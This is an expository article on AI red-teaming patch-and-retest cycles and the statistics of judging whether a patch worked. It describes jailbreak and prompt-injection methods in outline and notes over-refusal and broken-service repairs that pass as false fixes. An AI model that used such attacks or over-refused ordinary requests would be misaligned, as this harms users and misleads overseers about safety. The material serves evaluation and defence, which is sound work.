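# Patch-and-retest cycles in AI red-teaming and the independence of the retest

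## How a red-team finding becomes a patch and then a retest

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its failures before other people do. A red team may consist of people, programs or both. It might try to get dangerous advice out of a chatbot, or to make an AI assistant leak a user's files. The developer changes the system in response, then tests it again. By 2024 every major model developer claimed to do some red-teaming, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator.

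The first test is fairly easy to interpret, since an attack that works proves that the system has a weakness. The retest is harder to interpret because the developer has changed the system using the first results, and often the same people run both tests. A better score may mean that the system now resists attacks in general, or only that it resists the attacks its developer already knew about.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. The term is used more loosely in AI. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown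 University, acknowledged that the field had no agreed best practices. The usual definition also doesn't require independence from the developer. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), describes red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI".

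### Attacks, graders and patches

A finding is a successful attack that the red team has recorded and reported. Many findings are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page or a file, to override the model's instructions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's red team, gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant gives the user a malicious link.

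A grader, either a person or a program, decides whether an attack succeeded. In *PyRIT*, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red teams (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), the grader can be a fixed rule, an ordinary classifier or a generative model, and can return a yes or no or a point on a scale. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models judge hate speech or explicit content well enough but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where their team has called in specialists. People also tire. One of Ofcom's interviewees thought that red-teamers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing content.

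The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which Ofcom defines as the proportion of all prompts that lead the model to produce the specified harm. Other testers count differently, which can change the figure substantially. Suppose a red team tries 100 prohibited requests ten times each and gets 30 harmful answers, each to a different request. The success rate is 3% of attempts but 30% of requests. Models also respond differently to the same input between runs, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack no longer works.

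A patch is any change that a developer makes in response to findings, and it can apply to any of three layers. The developer can train the model further. It can add or retrain filters, which block some inputs before the model reads them or some outputs before the user sees them. Or it can change the product by altering which data and tools the model can reach or who may use the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application with an outdated component through which an attacker could have reached internal resources. The service fixed this without retraining a model, by updating the component and cutting it off from the network.

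The result of a retest depends on which layer was patched. A new filter doesn't change the model behind it, so a retest of the model alone would still find the failure. An attacker would also find it if the same model were later used in a product without the filter.

### One turn of the cycle

A red team first decides what its imagined attacker can do and wants to achieve. For models that act through software tools, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) then recommends using programs to generate attacks in bulk and human specialists to look for the multi-step failures that programs miss. The team records everything, including an agent's tool calls, memory reads and writes, and final answer. PyRIT keeps both the original wording of each prompt and the altered version that the target received. Nobody can reliably repeat the attack without this level of detail.

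The next step is to sort the findings into attack families. A family is a group of attacks that work for the same reason, however they are worded, so a patch that removes the reason should stop the whole group. Microsoft's team logs each attack under headings that include the technique, the weakness that made it possible and the impact. With language models, the weakness is the hard one to identify. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that they have little insight into why a given prompt elicited harmful content or which other strategies would do the same. As a result, teams often guess an attack's family from how it looks.

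The developer then turns the findings into training data. A recorded attack shows the model giving a bad answer, so someone has to supply a good one. A model that sees only refusals in training may come to refuse anything that resembles an attack. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole cycle, and one of its training methods pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form, each with an appropriate response. The system can also mix in examples from earlier safety training and ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems, so that the model keeps its older defences and its general ability.

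Retraining usually yields several candidate models. ReSI measures each candidate's attack success rate on a validation set and promotes the one with the largest drop, provided it still follows instructions and does not refuse too much. If no candidate qualifies, ReSI keeps the old model and ends the loop.

The retest follows the patch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends turning every discovered attack into an automated test that each new deployment must pass. In *Safin-1.5* (2026), which uses the ReSI procedure, the red-teaming methods attack each new version of the model afresh, so that the results include weaknesses that earlier updates introduced. Majumdar and colleagues likewise want developers to verify that a fix has not introduced new problems.

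Release is the last step, and it can put pressure on all the earlier ones. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, eleven participants described red-teaming that began after the software was built, and four described red-teaming just before public release, when any finding may mean expensive rework. Experts told Ofcom that some firms are so eager to deploy that they skip the fixing step altogether.

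### The Phi-3 "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft published an unusually full account of this process for Phi-3, a family of small language models that it released in April 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) sets out five stages:

1. Microsoft assembled safety datasets.
2. It trained the models on them, both by having them imitate good answers and by showing them pairs of answers in which one was better.
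3. It ran safety benchmarks to pick release candidates.
4. It gave those candidates to its in-house AI Red Team to attack.
5. It drew up a list of weaknesses from the benchmarks and the attacks, which fed the next round of datasets.

The red team simulated two kinds of user, both in single prompts and in longer conversations. A "low-skilled adversary" asked directly for harmful content, and an "intermediate adversary" used common encodings and publicly known jailbreaks. In the conversations, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, simulated the low-skilled user, while people wrote the intermediate user's messages by hand. PyRIT scored the answers, and the red team checked the scores and corrected them where necessary.

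Microsoft's training data consisted of public safety datasets, for some of which it had GPT-4 write new responses, and in-house data aimed at the specific risks the red team had reported. Microsoft describes the number of rounds only as "multiple" and "several".

Microsoft reports that the models produced on average 75% less harmful content after the cycle than before it, on a dataset of prompts that the red team had used. This is a relative reduction, so it could describe a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. Microsoft shows the underlying rates only in a chart, by category of harm, and warns that they run high because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. The "before" models had no safety alignment, so the 75% reflects the effect of the public datasets as well as the patches for particular findings. The prompts also came from the same team whose findings had shaped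 the training data.

The gain also came with more refusals of safe prompts. On XSTest, a public benchmark, the smallest model (Phi-3-mini) refused 75% of the unsafe prompts but also 23.2% of the safe ones. Its predecessor, Phi-2, had refused only 1.5% of the unsafe prompts and 0.4% of the safe ones.

Microsoft calls this red team "independent" in both the break-fix report and the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024). It was independent in one useful sense, because the people who did the safety training did not assess their own work. The red team worked separately from them and took its categories of harm from a company-wide standard, so the categories did not necessarily match those in the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same division of labour across Microsoft, where the red team only identifies risks and product teams develop the fixes.

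The red team was independent of the trainers, but it belonged to the same company and advised on the model over repeated rounds. By the last round, it was testing a model that its own advice had shaped. GPT-4 was also used in both training and testing. It wrote some of the training responses and served as one of the attackers, and on Microsoft's internal benchmark it both simulated the adversary and graded the answers.

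In August 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger model related to Phi-3 whose safety training used the same datasets with slightly more samples. The same red team tested it by hand in four languages. The model typically refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but a multi-turn role-play strategy elicited sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages, including English. The original Phi-3 tests had covered multi-turn attacks in English, so a gap in language coverage does not explain the failure. This is what one would expect if the patches had fixed familiar weaknesses but not similar ones, although Phi-3.5-MoE is a different model and the comparison is loose.

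### What the retest shares with the patch

The Phi-3 retest can be compared with the patch on four points. The less a retest shares with the patch on each point, the more independent it is.

If the prompts in the retest also shaped the training data, the model has in effect been trained on the test. The developer can avoid this by keeping some attacks out of the patch and saving them for the retest.

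Even when every attack in a retest is new, the attackers may be the same people or programs as before, with the same habits. CSET lists the make-up of the red team among the things that can change a red-teaming result. Attackers also differ in what they know. Some have grey-box access, which lets them see internals that ordinary attackers cannot, such as a filter's verdicts or the wording of its policy.

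Scenarios are the situations and harms under test, including the kind of user, the language, the prohibited topics and the number of messages. Phi-3's two personas were scenarios in this sense. A developer can hire all new attackers and still give them the scenarios from the previous round.

The grader is the easiest of the four to overlook. If a grader misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the red team never reports it, the patch never addresses it, and the same grader misses it again in the retest.

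A retest can take three forms. A replay runs the recorded attacks again, unchanged or lightly reworded. In a fresh search by the same team, the original attackers look for new ways into the patched system. In a fresh search by a new team, other people or programs, perhaps from an outside institute, look for them instead. Only a fresh search can include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or optimises against the particular defence under test, because the attacks in a replay predate that defence.

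| Retest | Attacks | Attackers | Scenarios | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Same | Same, through their recorded attacks | Same | Usually the same |
| Fresh search, same team | New | Same | Often the same | Usually the same |
| Fresh search, new team | New | New | New only if the team picks its own | New only if the team brings its own |

Results for the first two rows can differ widely. *RvB* (2026) describes an automated contest in which one side attacks and the other keeps improving a guardrail, a filter around the model. When the researchers replayed fixed sets of attacks from earlier rounds, each newer guardrail did better than the last, on old attacks as well as recent ones. Against the attacks produced as the contest went on, the defence succeeded 0% of the time in the early rounds and 45% by the final one. That is progress, but the replays alone would have made the guardrail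 look much closer to finished.

Zheng and colleagues similarly distinguish "resistance" to known threats from "resilience" to unforeseen ones. They trained four models on attacks from three automated methods, then tested them with X-Teaming, a method not used in the training. X-Teaming's average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. So training on findings can help against attacks it didn't include, though nearly a third of the X-Teaming attacks still worked.

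A red team can also replay attacks from one model on its successor. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) reports that Microsoft's red team found that strings of text an algorithm had optimised against a Phi-3 model did not work on Phi-4. This result does not show whether the same algorithm would find working strings if run on Phi-4 itself.

Developers still have good reason to run the cycle, because known holes are the easiest to exploit. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums and that real attackers mostly use simple techniques. They do not expect any system to become unbreakable, but they value repeated rounds of breaking and fixing because each round makes attacks harder. Replaying a recorded attack is the right way to test the patch for a known hole. If the attack still works, the patch has failed, regardless of who wrote the attack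 or how often the model has been exposed to it. Developers also cannot assume that a fix has worked. Ofcom cites 2023 research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that OpenAI's and Google's chatbots were producing false narratives at the same rate as before, five months after the two firms had reportedly strengthened their safeguards.

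## What a lower success rate on the retest does and does not show

If a developer patches a model and the attack success rate falls from 20% to 4%, the patch may have caused all, some or none of that fall. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares attack success rates to the results of clinical trials. The survival rate among a trial's own patients is only an estimate of how other patients will fare. An attack success rate is also an estimate, and what it estimates depends on the requests, the attacks, the number of tries and the grader. If any of these changes between the first test and the retest, the two rates may not be comparable. Even if none of them changes, a replay can show a large fall that the patch did not cause.

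### Findings that fail again by chance

A replay uses only the attacks that worked the first time. Because a model's answers vary between runs, some of those attacks were lucky.

Suppose a red team writes 1,000 attacks, each of which works 5% of the time, and tries each one once. It gets about 50 findings. The developer changes nothing, and the team replays the 50 findings once each. Every attack still works 5% of the time, so only two or three succeed, and the developer appears to have fixed about 95% of the findings.

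Real attacks vary in how reliably they work, and the size of the false improvement depends on that. An attack that works with probability p has a chance p of becoming a finding and then a chance p of working again on an unchanged model. The expected success rate of the replay is the sum of all the p² divided by the sum of all the p, which is below 100% unless every finding works every time. In a second invented collection, 20 attacks work 80% of the time and the other 980 work 3% of the time. The first test yields about 45 findings, of which about 14 work again on the unchanged model, so a patch that did nothing would appear to have fixed about 70% of them.

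The remedy is to replay each finding several times on the unpatched model too, as a control. The attempt that produced the finding can't count, because the team selected the attack for having worked that time. In the first example, replaying each of the 50 findings 20 times would make 1,000 attempts, of which about 50 would succeed on the unpatched model. If about 50 also succeed on the patched model, the patch did nothing. If ten succeed, the patch made those attacks about 80% less likely to work. With only one replay per finding, even a perfect score could be luck, because the unpatched model would resist all 50 about 8% of the time.

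A team can create the same illusion by allowing fewer tries on the retest. An attack that works with probability p on each independent try will work at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 5% and K = 50, that is 92%. So if the first test allows 50 tries per attack and the retest allows one, the success rate falls from 92% to 5% even if the model hasn't changed.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods. The higher rate came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the lower one from a single response. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 without a jailbreak. When they drew 50 answers to each request at a very random setting, their grader counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests.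 An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model and requests with one answer each, although it used a different grader.

Low success rates are also hard to compare because the counts are so small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a patch that halves the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each version of the model. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520. With those 520, the tester would expect about five harmful answers before the patch and two or three after it, and would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time.

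### The red team's search habits

Even with plenty of attempts, the success rate depends on where the team looks. Let q be the share of its attempts that it spends on a given attack family, and s the success rate of that family. The measured rate is the sum over all the families:

success rate = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃s₃ + …

A patch changes the values of s, while the attackers determine the values of q. The following numbers are invented.

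| Attack family | Team's share of attempts | Outsiders' share of attempts | Success rate before the patch | Success rate after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Before the patch, the team and the outsiders both measure a 20% attack success rate. Afterwards, the team measures 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.7%, and the outsiders measure 0.30 × 1% + 0.30 × 8% + 0.40 × 20% = 10.7%. The team correctly reports that the patch cut the success rate by about four-fifths, while the outsiders correctly report a cut of just under half.

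The patch in this example works best where the team searched most. This is natural when the team's findings supply the training data, since the team would have handed over 14 findings from family A for every one from family C. A patch may also help against families it did not target, but not necessarily equally. The agreement before the patch did not indicate that this would happen, because any mix of attempts gives the same overall success rate when every family has the same rate.

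Both figures are averages, and a persistent attacker can do better than average. Once the outsiders notice that family C still works, they can use it for every attempt. Their success rate then returns to 20%, the rate before the patch.

Reporting the success rate and number of attempts for each family lets readers apply their own weights. But the families that the team neglects will have the least data. If the team makes 1,000 attempts, only 50 fall in family C, and ten successes there would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%. A family that nobody on the team has thought of has a q of zero, so it drops out of the sum and reweighting cannot restore it. The overlap between the findings of two teams that searched separately can give a rough idea of what both have missed.

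Nobody outside the large developers knows much about the mix of attacks that real attackers use. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, the attack prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the queries. Most of the users were not attacking anything, so the gap does not show that the sets are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle whether they are.

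### Errors by the grader

The grader can also move the success rate without any change in what the model does. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a test with one response per request:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In another invented case, the true success rate is 20% both before and after the patch. Before the patch, the grader catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 22%. The patched model surrounds its harmful answers with warnings, and the grader now catches only 60% of those answers, so the measured rate falls to 16%.

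Graders make more mistakes on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two graders, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often marked a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. A patch may change a model's style enough to cause similar grading errors, so it is worth having people check a sample of the grader's verdicts on both versions, including answers it judged harmless.

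Some of the requests in a test set may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published test set. Answering would have clearly violated OpenAI's policy in only one case; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A patch that made a model refuse all ten would lower its attack success rate, but part of the drop would come from refusing questions the model was free to answer.

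### When the retest finds nothing

The success rate may be above zero even if every attack in the retest fails. If each of n independent attempts works with probability p, the chance that none of them works is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so after n failures in a row the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for use with more than 30 patients.

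Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts on a patched model and none succeeds. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is then about 1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the team would still see no successes 74% of the time, but an attacker who automated 10,000 attempts could expect about ten.

The calculation requires independent attempts, which red teams rarely make. Kaur would count a specialist who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one in light of the last reply, as having run one trial. If five specialists run separate campaigns and all fail, that makes five trials. The rule of three is too crude for so small a number, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45%, so five failed campaigns are compatible with a sixth having almost an even chance of success.

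Rewording the same attacks has a similar effect. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the success rate when no attack succeeds then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the grouping statistically where it matters.

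Published results don't always allow such a calculation. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the risk per response is unknown.

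Even with careful counting, the limit covers only the kinds of attack that the team sampled. In the example of the three families, suppose that a patch stops A and B completely while C still works 20% of the time. A team that never tries C makes 300 attempts, has no successes and reports a limit of 1%. That limit is correct for the team's own mix of attacks, but outsiders who use C in 40% of their attempts succeed 8% of the time. If the team made 30,000 attempts without a success, its limit would fall to 0.01%, and the outsiders would still succeed 8% of the time.

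A clean result is stronger evidence that a system is acceptable if the search would probably have found any weakness. Kaur measures this strength by how far the result should shift the odds between a weak system and an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure shifts the odds ninefold in favour of "acceptable". If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate how often a campaign breaks weak systems, testers need a system they know is weak, and in a retest they can use the unpatched model. If a team can't break that model in the time allowed, its failure to break the patched one is little evidence that the patched one is acceptable.

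A clean retest is also much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. If none of 520 independent prompts produces a harmful response, the odds favoring a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% rise almost 14-fold, while the odds favoring 0.05% over 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. A developer can therefore learn a good deal from a clean retest about everyday failures, but very little about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

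### Replaying the same suite in every round

Many developers run the same suite of attacks after every patch. The confidence limits above assume that nobody chose the patch by looking at how it performed on those attacks. If someone did, the model is no longer independent of the test data, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that this loss of independence invalidates the usual limits.

Selection alone can lower the reported success rate. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate patches on a suite of 200 attacks, and every patch leaves a true success rate of 10%. If the results vary independently, the best patch will score about 6% on average. The developer picks that patch and reports 6%, though it is no better than the other 19. ReSI promotes its retrained models in the same way, so the final figure has to come from a separate test.

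The error can grow much faster when each patch depends on the results of earlier ones. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) examines how many questions an analyst can reliably answer from one random sample. In red-teaming, the sample is the suite of attacks, and each question asks for the success rate against one candidate model. The number of attacks needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates if the developer chooses them all in advance, but it may have to grow in direct proportion to the number of candidates if the developer chooses each one after seeing earlier scores.

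Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, state the same contrast in terms of error. After k measurements on n examples, the largest error is of the order of √(log k / n) for choices made in advance and, at worst, √(k / n) for adaptive ones. These expressions omit constants, so only their growth is meaningful. When a developer goes from 10 candidates to 100, the first bound grows by a factor of about 1.4 and the second by about 3.2. To offset this, the developer would need twice as many attacks in the first case and ten times as many in the second.

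A simple example in the appendix to Dwork and colleagues' paper shows where the extra error comes from. In a loose red-teaming version, a developer tests 100 small changes to a model, none of which has any real effect. By chance, about half slightly lower the success rate on the suite, and the developer keeps and combines those. These errors all point the same way, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the combined patch looks like a real improvement even though it does nothing against new attacks. This happens even if the developer looks at the scores only once before combining the changes.

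These are worst cases, and machine-learning practice has turned out better than they suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared scores on reused and fresh test sets in over a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site that runs prediction contests. It found little evidence of a substantial problem, although Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited Kaggle as clear evidence of harm from reusing a test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Feldman and colleagues tried to exploit ImageNet's test set using only its scores, and gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 queries.

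Relying heavily on the Kaggle evidence in red-teaming is risky. Kaggle's contestants saw their scores but not the test data. A red team normally gives the developer the attacks, and the developer already knows that the model should refuse or answer safely. The developer can then train on the same examples that the retest will replay.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much scores rise when the test set is used to choose a model's settings. They trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks and chose settings such as the learning rate with either a separate validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, it made no difference in 48.3% of runs. As a check, they also trained models directly on the test examples,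 and those models scored 100% on the image tasks and at least 98.9% on the language tasks. Using a fixed suite to pick the best of several patches resembles choosing settings on the test set. Training on findings and then replaying them is closer to training on the test examples, where a near-perfect score is almost no evidence of how the model will do on new ones.

A developer learns less from a fixed suite with each round of patching. By the third or fourth patch, a model that has become more robust in general will pass the suite, but so will a model that has only learned to resist the attacks in it, so passing no longer distinguishes the two. Failing is still informative because it shows that an old vulnerability has reopened. A developer can slow this decline by restricting what each test reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues,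 2015) describes a procedure that checks a result from the training data against hidden test data. If the result holds up, the procedure only confirms it. Otherwise, it returns the test figure with noise deliberately added.

### OpenAI's fall from 10.0% to 0%

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which covers three models, reports a replay to which these tools apply. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to measure how many an attacker could get the model to solve despite the safeguards. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards from the first campaign, it solved 10.0% under the jailbreak. After OpenAI added more mitigations, the rate fell to 0% "for this attack".

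The 10.0% is a share of tasks, all attempted with one jailbreak, so it does not mean that one jailbreak in ten worked. With blocking off, the jailbreak left the model's skill almost intact, so the low score was due to the safeguards and not to the jailbreak making the model too confused to do the work.

Chance probably explains little of the fall. OpenAI had picked this jailbreak as the best its searches found, so luck may have inflated its first score. But even if luck had doubled the score and the true rate was 5%, an unchanged system would score zero on a hypothetical run of 100 independent tasks only about 0.6% of the time. The tasks are not fully independent, because the same safeguards act on all of them, but a fall to zero over a run of that size would still be good evidence that the mitigations stopped the jailbreak. By the rule of three, 300 tasks with no success would put the upper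 limit on this jailbreak's success rate at 1% for tasks of this kind.

The result covers only one attack, though. In the formula for search habits, it brings one value of s to zero and leaves the others unknown. Replaying the exact attack can't even show whether a reworded version would work. OpenAI also says the attack informed its choice of mitigations. The attack's success rate would likely be 0% against either a narrow patch for this jailbreak or a broad one for its whole family.

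The 10.0% was the score of the best jailbreak OpenAI could find against the earlier safeguards, and the 0% was the score of that same jailbreak against the new ones. A before-and-after comparison for the search as a whole would instead need the score of the best jailbreak that an equally long search could find against the new safeguards. OpenAI's result supports the claim that it closed the most serious hole its automated search had found, and OpenAI limits its claim to that with the words "for this attack". There is reason to expect that a new search would score above zero, because the same card reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which had grey-box access, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its testing.

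## What training on findings changes in the model

The doubt about how broad OpenAI's patch was applies to any model trained on findings. A model can learn to resist an attack in several ways, only some of which help against the next attack.

### Turning findings into training data

The good response the developer pairs with a recorded attack depends on the kind of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the model can simply refuse. In a prompt injection, the user has a legitimate task, and a refusal would stop the attack but leave the task undone, so the model should ignore the planted instruction and finish the task.

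*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to train an agent, a model that acts through software tools, to complete a user's task despite an attack. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records the unpatched agent's actions on a task with no attack present, then plants the attack and trains the agent to take the same actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the attacked task itself. It earns a reward of 1 if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the attack but stops halfway gets the same 0 as one that obeys the attacker, so the reward alone does not indicate which failure to correct.

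Some developers have only a few findings to train on. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an automated system that starts from a single bad example. It forms a hypothesis about why the example worked, then proposes variations, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. For each variation, it writes 20 harmful requests and replaces the harmful parts to make 20 harmless ones. Ten rounds with five or six variations each produce roughly 1,000 to 1,200 harmful requests, all derived from one finding.

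ReSI used harmless requests to prevent over-refusal, and A3 also used them to keep the model from learning other overly broad rules. One failure A3 addressed was sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. Its training conversations showed users rejecting correct answers, and a model that saw only those might learn never to change its answer. A3 therefore added conversations in which the model had made a mistake and the user was right to object.

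Like ReSI, A3 mixes in ordinary training data, for which the target model writes the answers. The right amount varies by model. With settings that suited a Qwen model, a simpler data mix cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by using ordinary data for 85% of Llama's training, but then the rate of sycophantic answers fell by little more than two percentage points.

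A patch can also use findings without training any model. In *RvB*, GPT-4o-mini reads the jailbreaks that worked, looks for what they have in common and writes new rules for the guardrail.

### Wording, family or general rule

Suppose a red team finds that an email assistant obeys a planted message that says the user's task is finished and then sets a new one. After training on this finding, the assistant may have learned to ignore only that message, or to ignore any claim in an email that its task is finished, which would cover the attack family. It may have learned the general rule of treating emails as information and taking instructions only from the user. Or it may now give up whenever an email looks odd.

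Each of these lessons produces a different pattern of results across four tests:

| What the model learned | Recorded attack | Same family, new wording | New family | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Resists | Fails | Fails | Helps |
| The attack family | Resists | Resists | Fails | Mostly helps |
| The general rule | Resists | Resists | Resists | Helps |
| To refuse anything suspicious | Resists | Resists | Often resists | Refuses |

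A replay covers only the first test, where all four models look the same. New wordings of the attack show whether the model learned more than the wording, and attacks from a family absent from the training data show whether it learned more than the family. The tester also needs harmless inputs that look like attacks, such as an email from a colleague with a list of things to do, to distinguish a model that learned the general rule from one that treats everything as suspicious.

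Real models fall somewhere between these rows, so the tester has to compare rates, again with the unpatched model as a control. If the model already resisted a family before the patch, its resistance afterwards is not evidence of what the patch changed.

### Refusing more as a false fix

A developer who looks only at the attack success rate may end up choosing the model that refuses most. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tried them on small open models. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the unpatched model's score and a perfect score. In one experiment, on jailbreaks, a separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark,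 the methods that failed this check closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the trained model helped with only 6% of harmless requests, while the check required 58%.

Agents can fail in a similar way, and testing them on harmless tasks may not reveal it. He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a filter that screens what an agent reads, against a set of prompt injections called ChatInject. Without a defence, a small Qwen agent carried out the attacker's task in 46.19% of test cases. With the filter, the rate was 0.24%, and the agent did slightly better on tasks with no attack than it had without the filter. But during attacks, it finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, compared with 31.90% with no defence. The filter discards everything in a flagged page or file, including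 information the user needed. Testers therefore see this drop only if they also count completed user tasks during attacks.

*RvB* reports the software equivalent in a separate experiment, where AI agents repaired ten vulnerabilities in a pharmacy-management program. When a comparison system without a red team made the repairs, the attack failed in up to 60% of cases only because the repair had broken the service. RvB's own repairs never did this. RvB also required the service to keep working for a repair to count as a success, which is the simplest protection against this kind of false fix.

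### Whether more successful attacks make better training data

He et al. tested whether a red team that breaks more systems supplies better training data. They ran two automated red-teamers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark for agents. Each task pairs a user's goal with an attacker's goal. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once against the model Qwen3-4B and produced 7,132 working attacks to train on, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The gap in tasks broken was small against Llama-8B, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

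The researchers trained defenders on each collection and tested them on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither red-teamer had supplied. ChatInject consists of prewritten attacks. TAP and a genetic search are adaptive and revise each attack based on the defender's behaviour, for up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of the 40 tasks on which the most effective of the three attacks succeeded, and the share of 97 harmless tasks that each defender completed.

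| Defender and training method | Attack success, RL-Hammer data | Attack success, PISmith data | Harmless tasks done, RL-Hammer data | Harmless tasks done, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

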